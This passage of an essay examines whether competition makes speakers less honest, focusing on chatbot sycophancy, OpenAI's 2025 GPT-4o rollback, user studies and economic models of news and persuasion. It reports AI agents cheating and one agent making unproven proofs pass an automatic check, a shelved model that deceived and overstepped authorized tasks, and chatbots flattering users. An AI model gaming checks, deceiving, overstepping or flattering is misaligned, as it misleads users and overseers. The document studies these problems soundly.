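On one problem, cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted a single cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheater.

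A cheat can spread even faster when AI agents share a library. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent in a mathematics project found a way to make unproven statements pass an automatic check. The system stored every accepted proof in a library where the other agents looked for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

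Imitation and competition probably operate together in markets. Yang and colleagues' merchants read their rivals' listings before writing their own, so they may have fabricated features to avoid losing sales, to copy their rivals, or both. The reciprocity in Li and colleagues' emails is similarly ambiguous. An experiment could separate the two causes by showing a seller its rivals' successful lies while guaranteeing its own sales.

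## Chatbot makers competing for users

Chatbot makers sell answers directly, so they have their own reason to slant them. A chatbot can please a user by praising a weak business plan or agreeing that a quarrel was the other person's fault. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or favour their views, and it counts as degraded honesty when it misleads. According to the Moloch argument, companies that would rather give frank advice will keep adding flattery, because their users would otherwise leave for a more agreeable rival.

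### How approval turns into agreement

El and Zou trained their models on the choices of simulated customers, but a chatbot company has real users to learn from. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, scores a model's answers on several things during training, including whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The weight of each score affects what the model learns. Suppose a frank answer gets 10 points for accuracy and 4 for popularity, while a flattering one gets 8 and 7. If popularity has a weight of *w*, the flattering answer wins when

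8 + 7*w* > 10 + 4*w*, which simplifies to *w* > 2/3.

A company that raises *w* from 0.5 to 0.8 will get a more flattering model, although nobody there asked for one.

User approval also affects which version of a model the company releases. In an A/B test, the company gives different versions to different groups of users and compares how much they like and use each one. If people come back more often to the version that agrees with them, that version does better in the test. Rivals can run the same tests and will probably get the same result.

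A company without competitors might do all this too, since it would also want people to use its product more. Competition makes the problem worse only if it leads companies to give approval more weight than they otherwise would, or stops them from giving it less.

### The April 2025 update

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. By Sunday the company had decided something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

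When training the update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. None of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The test results were generally good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model.

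Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025). Four employees said that users in an A/B test preferred the answers from one version of ChatGPT and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that this version was too eager to keep conversations going and validated people in over-the-top language.

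The test is evidence from real users for the reward premise. But the update also changed the model's memory and gave it more recent data, so flattery may not explain the whole gain. The reward also didn't last. ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as everyone had the update. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential.

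The rollback was also incomplete. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. The company kept that version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones, and didn't replace GPT-4o as the default until August.

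Neither account suggests that a rival's chatbot prompted the April update. The episode shows how a company can unintentionally produce a flattering model, but it doesn't show that competitors forced the company to do so.

### "Code Orange"

Events in the autumn of 2025 are better evidence of competitive pressure. GPT-5, the new default model, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again, and users could choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

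That month Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people who could see the message, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users 5 percent by the end of the year.

This is close to what the pressure premise describes. A company had made its product less flattering, some customers disliked the result, and a senior manager connected their reaction to competition. However, a company can pursue a target for daily users without flattery. Faster or more accurate answers would also help to meet it, and a chatbot can be warm while telling someone that they are wrong.

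The shared-loss premise is harder to judge. If every chatbot became equally flattering, no company would have an advantage, but people might use all of them more. The companies would then gain at the public's expense, as Hearst and Pulitzer may have done. Lawsuits and lost trust could offset that gain. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of them died, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits.

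### Do people prefer flattery?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. When the models were given posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, they took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases.

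They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the third, people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either supported or criticized them. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were, on a seven-point scale, among people who got supportive answers.

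| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the supportive answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the model again. They also trusted it more, and many described it as objective or fair. Whether an answer sounded warm or mechanical made no significant difference to how much it changed people's judgment of the conflict, so making chatbots sound less friendly wouldn't solve the problem.

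The third experiment is a weaker test of whether honesty loses to flattery than the imagined conflicts are, though it looks the most realistic. According to the paper's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants had presumably behaved quite well, and for them the critical chatbot was the misleading one. In the imagined conflicts, the critical reply matched the community's verdict, so they are good evidence that people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one that blames them, though participants were being blamed for things they hadn't done.

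Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version for comparison. They found that people often took neutral answers as approval. They asked people what they would do but didn't follow them to see whether they came back.

### Advertising in chatbots

Return visits became more valuable in February 2026, when OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT. By August 31 the ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), which says they support the free version. In October OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported over 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

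Google has also tested advertisements in AI Mode, the chatbot-like part of its search engine. In early December, Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, reported that Google was preparing to put them in its Gemini chatbot to make up for a slowdown in its advertising business. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, described a vacancy for an engineering director to build the system, which would use several messages from a conversation to work out which products might interest the user. Google has long relied on advertising and hardly needed OpenAI's example, although this looks like one competitor following another.

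Advertising strengthens the incentive to please users. A subscriber who chats twice as much pays the same fee and costs more to serve, whereas a user who sees advertisements brings in more money with every visit. Advertisers may also gain directly from sycophancy. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to buy an expensive bicycle, and is already inclined to, is more likely to buy one after an encouraging answer.

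For now, a billion dollars a year spread over more than a billion weekly users is less than a dollar each, although some users will have seen far more advertisements than others. OpenAI chooses the advertisements in a separate system from the one that writes the replies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that this prevents a fault in the advertising system from delaying an answer. The separation also makes it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular reply, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from training the model on how often people return.

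### Sycophantic advice that narrowed disagreements

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (July 2026, revised October 2026), by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann, presents the best evidence against the idea of a race. They first asked whether sycophantic advice distorts people's decisions.

About 1,500 Americans each worked through 10 of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing in shares or estimating a tax bill. In each task they first said which way they were leaning. In some tasks they then discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes before making it, and in others they decided without a chat. The usual version imitated products like ChatGPT. A more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

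| | No chat | Usual chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, in standard deviations | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The usual chatbot favoured the user's side but still narrowed the gap between people's decisions by about a fifth. It also made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost as wide as when people decided alone, but didn't widen it.

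Most experts had expected the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3 percent predicted that the chatbot would widen the gap. The respondents had just answered questions about sycophancy, which may have made them more pessimistic than usual.

The likely explanation is that a biased adviser can still tell people something they didn't know. Even with the usual chatbot, more than a third of the arguments went against the user's leaning. Users may also allow for the flattery. Suppose one person leans towards putting 70 percent of their savings into shares and another towards 30 percent, and the chatbot's unbiased estimate of the best figure is 50. To please them, it shifts its recommendation 5 points towards each user's leaning, telling the first 55 and the second 45. If both know about the shift, they infer that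 the unbiased estimate is 50 and move halfway towards it. They end up at 60 and 40, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20.

If the chatbot slants its advice by 15 points and the users still correct for only 5, they end up at 65 and 35. That 30-point gap is smaller than before but larger than it would be if they knew how much the chatbot flattered them. This fits the results for the more sycophantic version and the finding that the usual chatbot narrowed the gap less for people who seldom used AI outside the study, since they would have had less practice correcting for flattery.

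Of the 30 tasks, the chatbot noticeably widened the gap in only one, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. With that many tasks, one or two results this strong would be expected by chance alone.

These findings don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a supportive adviser with a critical one rather than with no adviser. Cheng and colleagues also studied quarrels, in which people have more pride at stake than over a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that flattery may do more harm in such cases.

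### Is sycophancy increasing?

Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that the market was making chatbots more sycophantic. They sent the opening messages from their experiment, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies, including models current in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Among models released since 2024, the share of supportive arguments fell by an estimated 0.24 percentage points a year, but this trend was not significant.

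That estimate is somewhat uncertain, but not enough to be consistent with a rapid race. The reported significance level implies a range from a fall of about 1.8 points a year to a rise of about 1.3. Even at the top of that range, models would take more than a decade to rise by the 15 points that separate the study's two chatbots.

Users showed no preference for more flattery either. After each conversation, they rated the chatbot and chose whether to keep it or switch to a different one for a later task. The researchers carried out this choice for 1 percent of participants, so it had a small real stake. The table compares the effect of making a chatbot more sycophantic with the effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

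| | More sycophantic instead of usual | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Share choosing the same chatbot again | −1.5 points | +5.3 points |

Users slightly disliked extra flattery, though the effect on the last measure could be due to chance. Their preference for the better model was about three times as large. A company that wanted to win these users would have done better to improve its model than to make it more agreeable.

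### Why a race predicts a trend

All 102 models were sycophantic, but that alone doesn't confirm the Moloch argument. People like agreement, and companies train models on what people like, so a monopolist's chatbot would probably be sycophantic too. The argument also implies that sycophancy should rise with every round of releases, because if users always preferred the slightly more agreeable of two chatbots, each company would gain by making its own a little more agreeable than its rivals'. Sycophancy isn't rising in this way, at least on this measure.

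The lack of a trend could also mean that the race is over. Suppose users like more support until 62 percent of a chatbot's arguments favour them, and dislike anything beyond that. Companies that started at 50 percent and kept adopting whichever version won their A/B tests would rise to 62 percent and stop. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the first few models in their sample were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. That would fit a rise that ended around 2024, although the early models differed from later ones in many other ways.

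If so, the companies could be trapped even if they aren't racing to make their chatbots more sycophantic. Each might prefer to offer franker advice but expect to lose users by doing so alone. Conlon and Schwardmann can't rule this out, because they tested a more sycophantic chatbot but not a less sycophantic one. The complaints about GPT-5 suggest that a company could lose users by making its chatbot more honest, as do the results of Cheng and colleagues, if they extend beyond personal quarrels.

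The savings example suggests one reason for this disadvantage. Users accustomed to 5 points of shading will correct for it even if a new chatbot is honest. If the chatbot recommends 50 to the person who leaned towards 70, that person will take it to mean 45. The honest chatbot will therefore seem more critical than it is until its users learn that it doesn't shade its answers.

Users differ, though, in whether they want flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines posts and comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written in the second half of 2025. Some users realized ChatGPT was flattering them when they put the same question to Claude or Gemini, which criticized what ChatGPT had praised. Others, especially people who were isolated or coping with trauma, wanted affirmation and found it helpful.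 The researchers searched for posts about flattery, so their sample doesn't show how common either group is. But if both are large, the market may resemble the version of the news game in which one outlet does well by being honest because its rival isn't. A company could then sell candour to the users who want it, while other users continued to get flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann would have missed some kinds of sycophancy. They counted the arguments in a model's first reply to a question about an economic decision, and they scored a reply as balanced if it contained no arguments for either side, which happened about a quarter of the time. The April 2025 update, however, praised people and encouraged their feelings, and the most serious cases that the Times found developed over weeks or months. People don't have time to become attached to a chatbot in a three-minute chat about a tax bill,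 and those who would find extra flattery tiresome in such a chat might still return daily to a companion that offered it. The study's two other measures, of how much models agreed with users and flattered them, showed no upward trend either, but they were based on the same short replies.

The study also did not observe companies' earnings or users switching between products. It tested models obtained directly from the developers, without the memory of past conversations that ChatGPT can have. By September 2026, after seven months of advertising in ChatGPT, new models were not visibly more sycophantic, but a company could tune the advertising-funded product separately.

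### The release that OpenAI gave up

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

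Giving up a planned release of a leading model puts a company at a disadvantage when rivals keep releasing theirs, so OpenAI's decision to do so is evidence against a strict version of the pressure premise. In April 2025, OpenAI had released a model despite its own testers' doubts because users liked it. This time it held the model back because it had a failed test rather than a vague feeling that something was off. As Mowshowitz's argument about slack would suggest, a large company with a loyal audience can survive missing a release, but a smaller one might not.

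The case is less informative about flattery. An AI system that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is a poor product for anyone who relies on it for work, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales as well as acting on principle. Sycophancy is harder to give up because many users like it. A stronger test would be whether OpenAI would block a model that did well with users and whose only fault was flattery. After the 2025 episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good.

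## When competition makes speakers more honest

Comparing ChatGPT's answers with a rival chatbot's helped some users notice its flattery. Many lawyers and economists expect competition to work this way in general. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) cites a count of 126 US Supreme Court opinions that allude to the idea that truth wins in a competitive market. If the idea is right, the no-remedy premise is false, because competition supplies its own remedy.

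### Rivals who publish what others hide

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied people who try to sway a decision with verifiable information, which they can withhold but can't fake.

Suppose an electric bicycle can travel 20, 40, 60 or 80 km on one charge, each equally likely, and its seller holds a certified test result. A trusting buyer who sees no result assumes the average, 50 km, so sellers of 20 km and 40 km models keep quiet. A sceptical buyer reasons that the seller of an 80 km model would have published the result, so an unpublished result must be 20, 40 or 60 km, which averages 40 km. The seller of a 60 km model would therefore publish too, which lowers the average for unpublished results to 30 km, so the seller of a 40 km model would also publish. Only the seller of a 20 km model stays silent, so the sceptical buyer can work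 out the true range even when the seller is a monopolist.

To reason this way, the buyer has to know that the seller has a test result, which results are possible and what the seller wants. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can make much of this knowledge and reasoning unnecessary if the speakers' interests are opposed enough. A rival who has the test result for the 20 km model will publish it, so even the trusting buyer will learn it. Gentzkow and Shapiro describe the condition as requiring that, whatever the truth is, at least one speaker wants the audience to know it and the audience hears from every speaker.

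American newspapers came close to meeting this condition in the 1870s, when most of them openly supported a party. The *New York Sun* broke the story of the Crédit Mobilier scandal, in which congressmen, most of them Republicans, had taken bribes for their votes. The *Albany Evening Journal*, a Republican paper, called the accusation a lie. A study by Gentzkow, Edward Glaeser and Claudia Goldin, cited by Gentzkow and Shapiro, found that Democratic and independent papers gave the scandal more space and reported more of the key facts. In the early weeks, people who read only a Republican paper were much less likely to learn those facts. But many people in large cities read more than one paper and could piece the story together.

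The scandal also shows how this theory differs from the Moloch argument. Competition informed the careful reader but didn't make the *Albany Evening Journal* honest. The theory is about what an audience can learn from all the speakers together, and each of them may still be misleading.

The theory fails when every speaker wants to hide the same thing. If all electric bicycles have batteries that sometimes catch fire, no manufacturer gains by saying so. The hotel chains were rivals but still hid their charges, because guests who knew about the charges were less profitable for all of them. The theory also fails if speakers can fake evidence. A language model can write an invented test result as easily as a real one, so the buyer needs some way to verify it.

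### When competition cannot reduce information

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which competition makes people less informed even though nobody lies. Two companies each sell a drug that works for 20 percent of patients. Each company can either let patients find out whether its drug works for them or reveal nothing. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work. The table gives the percentage of patients who buy from each company, with company A first.

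| | B reveals nothing | B reveals its results |
|---|---|---|
| **A reveals nothing** | 25, 25 | 40, 20 |
| **A reveals its results** | 20, 40 | 34, 34 |

If neither company reveals its results, the cautious patients buy nothing and the companies split the remaining patients. If only A reveals its results, it sells to the 20 percent of patients for whom its drug works, and the others who are willing to buy, 40 percent of all patients, choose B's untested drug. Each company therefore does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, even though both would sell more if both revealed their results. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A cartel would reveal both companies' results because that increases their total sales, so patients would learn more than they do under competition.

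The result reverses if each company can also publish results for the other's drug. If both companies are silent, A can raise its sales from 25 to 40 percent by revealing for whom B's drug fails. B can do the same to A, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium.

Gentzkow and Kamenica turn this into a general condition, which they call Blackwell-connectedness. It holds if each speaker, whatever the others reveal, can alone bring about any more informative result that the whole group could produce. If the speakers would reveal more by colluding than by competing, at least one of them must prefer the fuller disclosure. That speaker can produce it alone, so the less informative result can't be an equilibrium. Competition therefore never leads to less information than collusion would. If the condition fails, competition does lead to less information for some speaker preferences.

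The guarantee extends to adding speakers if all of them also have access to the same evidence. A result is then an equilibrium only if no speaker wants to add information to it, and a newcomer can rule out equilibria but can't create new ones. So the least informative equilibrium with the newcomer can't be less informative than the least informative one without. If the speakers' interests are completely opposed, only the most informative results are equilibria.

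News outlets often fail the condition because each knows most about its own reporting. In another of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two outlets cover a breaking story. Each can publish at once from public information, or check the facts and publish later. Good reporters check faster than poor ones, so the delay shows how good an outlet's reporters are. Only a quarter of outlets have good reporters, so an outlet that checks usually looks worse than a rival that rushes. Suppose the owners value informing the public half as much as they would need to for it to outweigh the lost readers. Each outlet then gets a payoff of 2.5 if both rush and 3.5 if both check, but if only one rushes, it gets 4 and its rival gets 2.

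An embargo on early publication would end this dilemma. Taking time to check would no longer put an outlet at a disadvantage, and the only outlet to skip the checks would get 3 instead of 3.5.

The model assumes that speakers report their findings truthfully, so these results describe how much speakers reveal, not whether they lie. It also assumes that audiences can absorb everything without effort, so one speaker's useless messages can't keep them from hearing a rival. AI makes this second assumption less realistic because it makes text easier to produce. In the earlier model of searching for good content, people stop looking when there is too much to sort through.

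### How opposite biases can cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply similar ideas to AI. They ask whether someone who consults several AIs, each serving its maker's interests, can do as well as someone with one perfectly loyal AI. Their game has four steps:

1. Each provider commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its AI responds at every point in any conversation. Releasing a trained model is a commitment of this kind.
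2. The user learns what the rules are, for instance from experience, and decides how to question the AIs.
3. A case comes up. The AIs have some information about it that the user lacks, and the user may have some that the AIs lack.
4. After the conversations, the user acts. Everyone's payoff depends on the action and on the truth.

The central assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' values comes close to the user's. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be what action *a* is worth to the user when the truth is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be what it is worth to provider *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

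*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* is within ε of *u*(*a*, *y*)

for every action and every truth. No single provider has to share the user's values.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AIs that drug companies built or sponsored. Suppose one company sells drug X and another sells drug Y. The right drug is worth 10 to the patient and the wrong one 4. The doctor cares only about the patient. Each company also cares about the patient, but values a sale of its own drug at 8.

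| | Doctor | Company X | Company Y | Average of the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs X and gets X | 10 | 18 | 10 | 14 |
| Patient needs X and gets Y | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Patient needs Y and gets X | 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Patient needs Y and gets Y | 10 | 10 | 18 | 14 |

Each company prefers its own drug for every patient, so neither is a trustworthy adviser. But the average of the two companies' values is always 4 more than the doctor's value. The biases cancel because the doctor prescribes one drug or the other, so any sale one company makes is a sale the other loses.

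Suppose 60 percent of patients need X, and only the AIs can tell which ones. If neither AI gives any useful information, the doctor prescribes X to everyone. The average payoff is then 7.6 for the doctor, 15.6 for company X and 7.6 for company Y. If Y's AI told the truth, Y's payoff would rise to 13.2, so it is not an equilibrium for both AIs to withhold information.

Company Y could raise its payoff slightly, to 14, by having its AI also recommend Y for two thirds of the patients who need X. The doctor would lose nothing by following the AI's recommendations of Y, since half of them would be right. But company X would then get only 9.2, and could raise this to 14.8 by having its own AI tell the truth.

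The same reasoning rules out every other arrangement that leaves the doctor with less than 10. In any such arrangement, revealing the truth would raise the doctor's payoff and the companies' average payoff by the same amount, so at least one company would gain by revealing it. Once both AIs are honest, neither company can change what the doctor learns, so honesty is an equilibrium.

### What the theorems guarantee

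Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result, which differ in how the user behaves:

- **A user who questions every AI and reasons perfectly.** If a perfectly loyal AI could teach this user the best action, the user does at least as well in every Nash equilibrium as with the loyal AI, minus 2ε.
- **A user who reports their beliefs honestly and sometimes picks a worse action by mistake.** This user still comes close to the best possible result if the conversations give a good estimate of what each action is worth. That holds with enough rounds of conversation if the user's information and the AIs' information are substitutes, meaning that either becomes less useful once you have the other. The user loses 2ε, plus an amount that depends on the errors in the estimates and in the choice of action.
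- **A user who tests all the AIs and then relies on the best one.** The 2ε guarantee applies here without any assumption about how much a loyal AI could teach.

This works only if the providers react to one another. Collina and colleagues show why with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who ignores the defence reveals nothing, because the judge would then convict everyone. A defence lawyer who ignores the prosecutor identifies half of the guilty and leaves the rest indistinguishable from the innocent, so the judge acquits all of them. After hearing both, the judge still gets a third of the verdicts wrong, the same share as if everyone had been convicted. If each side had anticipated the other, the judge would have learned who was guilty.

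The simulations test the assumption and the conclusion separately. To test the assumption, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini judge 1,000 ethical scenarios using 100 rewordings of one instruction. The best weighted mix of these judgments had 52 percent less error than the best single rewording, measured against the answers from the original instruction. In a second test, the model rated films, and the best weighted mix had 71 percent less error than the best single rewording, measured against real people's ratings. A simple average of the film ratings did worse than the best single rewording, so the weights matter. In a third test, mixtures of nine language models matched individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys better than any one of the models did.

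To test the conclusion, they calculated the equilibria of the game in which the user picks one AI, using three small payoff tables with up to five or six providers. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user's payoff never fell below the guaranteed minimum, and it was usually higher. In most cases, adding a second provider improved it greatly. The providers were columns of numbers, not language models talking to people, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but can't show whether real companies would behave this way.

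Companies that all aim to serve users but err in different directions could also satisfy the assumption, though it may take many of them. Suppose a user has two possible actions and there are two possible truths. Under the paper's formula, it takes 254 AIs with independent errors to be 95 percent sure that a simple average of their values falls within 0.1 of the user's on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer may be enough in practice, especially with well-chosen weights. But the leading chatbots come from a handful of companies that train them in similar ways, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

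### Where the guarantee stops

Biases can't cancel if they all point the same way. Suppose people ask chatbots about their business plans, and 60 percent of the plans are good. Launching a good plan or dropping a weak one is worth 10 to the user, while launching a weak plan or dropping a good one is worth 4. Every chatbot maker cares about the user to the same extent but also gains 8 from each launch, perhaps because new businesses buy its other products.

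Every maker is now in the position of company X, and there is no company Y. If all the chatbots praise every plan, users launch every plan and get 7.6 on average, while each maker gets 15.6. A maker whose chatbot criticized the weak plans would get only 14.8, so no maker has a reason to change its chatbot. Weighting the makers differently doesn't help, because every weighted average has the same bias. The smallest possible ε is 4, so the theorem guarantees the user only 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, which is less than the user would get by always choosing wrong.

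If two makers were already completely frank, neither could hide anything by acting differently on its own, so frankness would also be an equilibrium. But all the makers would prefer the equilibrium in which they praise everything.

Flattery and engagement look much more like this case than the case of the two drug companies. Every company that sells advertisements gains when users come back, and all 102 chatbots in Conlon and Schwardmann's test favoured the user's side. Political bias may be easier to cancel, since some companies lean in opposite directions.

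The guarantee for a user who picks one AI also holds only if the user knows how much each AI is worth to them. Suppose a frank chatbot is worth 10 to users but they rate it at 8, while a flattering one is worth 7.6 but they rate it at 9. A maker that switched to frank advice would then lose users, and the proof depends on it gaining them. Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to have misjudged advisers in this way, since they gave higher ratings to the ones that took their side.

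Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the users in their model are unrealistically good at drawing conclusions and all want the same thing. The model's providers also care only about what users do, not which AI they pick, whereas real companies earn money from being chosen. That incentive could strengthen the case for honesty when users can recognize good advice and weaken it when they can't.

### News competition that resists pressure from outside

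Economists who study the news distinguish between bias that comes from owners, journalists or governments and bias that readers want. Competition works best against bias that readers don't want.

Gentzkow and Shapiro explain this with a simplified version of a model by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat. Several outlets hold the same damaging story, and a government offers to pay each of them to suppress it. Suppose the story would bring in $1 million, split among the outlets that print it. If only one outlet prints the story, it gets the whole million, so the government has to pay every outlet at least that much to keep them all quiet. A government willing to spend $5 million can silence five outlets but not six.

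Threats are harder to defeat this way. A government never has to carry out a threat that everyone obeys, so under some assumptions it can use the same threat against any number of outlets.

Two American cases fit the model fairly well. In 1971 a court stopped the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked them, offered them to the three main television networks, which all refused. The *Washington Post* accepted, and got an exclusive it wouldn't have had if the *Times* had still been publishing. In 2004 CBS agreed to a military request to delay broadcasting photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. It broadcast them when it learned that the *New Yorker* was about to publish some of them. In both cases a competitor made suppression pointless, though the networks' refusals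 show that having several outlets doesn't guarantee that one will publish.

Counting outlets can also overstate competition. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that a new outlet adds little if it reprints the same wire stories as the others. They also cite critics who link commercial pressure to cuts in reporting. These critics regard the BBC, which is sheltered from much of that pressure, as especially informative.

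### Outlets that slant towards their readers

Readers can cause bias even when they want the truth. When an outlet reports something surprising, they may reasonably suspect a mistake even if the report is right. Gentzkow and Shapiro study how this suspicion gives outlets an incentive to confirm what readers already believe, and how competition and later feedback weaken that incentive.

For example, suppose readers are 80 percent sure that their city council is solvent. Half of all outlets always find out the truth, and the other half are right 60 percent of the time. Readers can't tell which kind an outlet is, so they start by giving it a 50 percent chance of being the reliable kind. That chance falls to 31 percent if the outlet reports that the council is bankrupt and rises to 59 percent if it reports that the council is solvent. An outlet that knows the council is bankrupt can therefore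 protect its reputation by reporting that the council is solvent.

If the truth later comes out, the chance rises to 63 percent for an outlet that was right and drops to zero for one that was wrong. An outlet that cares about its average reputation then does better by telling the truth if the truth has more than a 31 percent chance of coming out. If each rival has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a false report, it takes four rivals to keep the outlet honest.

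Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* describes a real case in which four CBS employees resigned after rivals challenged a flawed report by the network's anchor Dan Rather. Shapiro says there that this might not have happened if CBS had owned everything.

Feedback doesn't help if readers want confirmation more than truth. "The Market for News", a 2005 article by Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer, models readers of this kind. Good Authority's *Media Competition and Media Bias* (2008) describes the article as focusing on bias that comes from demand. When readers in the model all share a belief, competing newspapers all slant towards it, and competition lowers their prices without making them more accurate.

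When readers disagree, competition can make each paper more extreme. Suppose readers' views are spread evenly from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. Everyone buys one paper, and reading one whose slant differs from their own view costs them 25 cents times the square of the difference. Two papers with the same slant would undercut each other until the price reached zero. With slants of −0.5 and 0.5, each can charge 50 cents. With slants of −1 and 1, each can charge a dollar, because fewer readers would switch to save a few cents. In this example, the papers settle at −1.5 and 1.5, more extreme than their most partisan readers.

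Someone who reads both papers can still work out the truth, since the slants cancel like the biases of the two drug companies. But this protects only people who consult both sides, not someone who relies on a single chatbot that has learned their politics.

The two accounts of slant rest on different assumptions about what readers want, so each may be right for different subjects. Mullainathan and Shleifer's model probably fits politics better than shopping, as the earlier experiments on demand for fact-checked news suggest.

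### Does competing make people less moral?

Competition could also affect honesty by changing how people feel about cheating. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this effect after earlier experiments had conflicting results. In one well-known experiment, people were less willing to give up money to save a mouse's life when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. Researchers using other designs later questioned how robust that finding was.

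To avoid depending on one experimental design, Huber and colleagues asked independent research teams to propose designs. They ran 45 of them online, randomly assigning 18,123 participants among them. Each design had one group that competed and one that didn't, and compared their behavior. In one, people solved puzzles and were paid 10 pence for each correct answer they reported. Those in the competing group also won 70 pence if they reported a higher score than a randomly chosen rival. This design measured dishonesty as the difference between reported and actual scores. Of the 45 designs, 23 measured cheating or deception, and most of the rest measured donations or generosity.

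Competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If you randomly picked one person who had competed and one who hadn't, the one who hadn't would behave better about 52 percent of the time.

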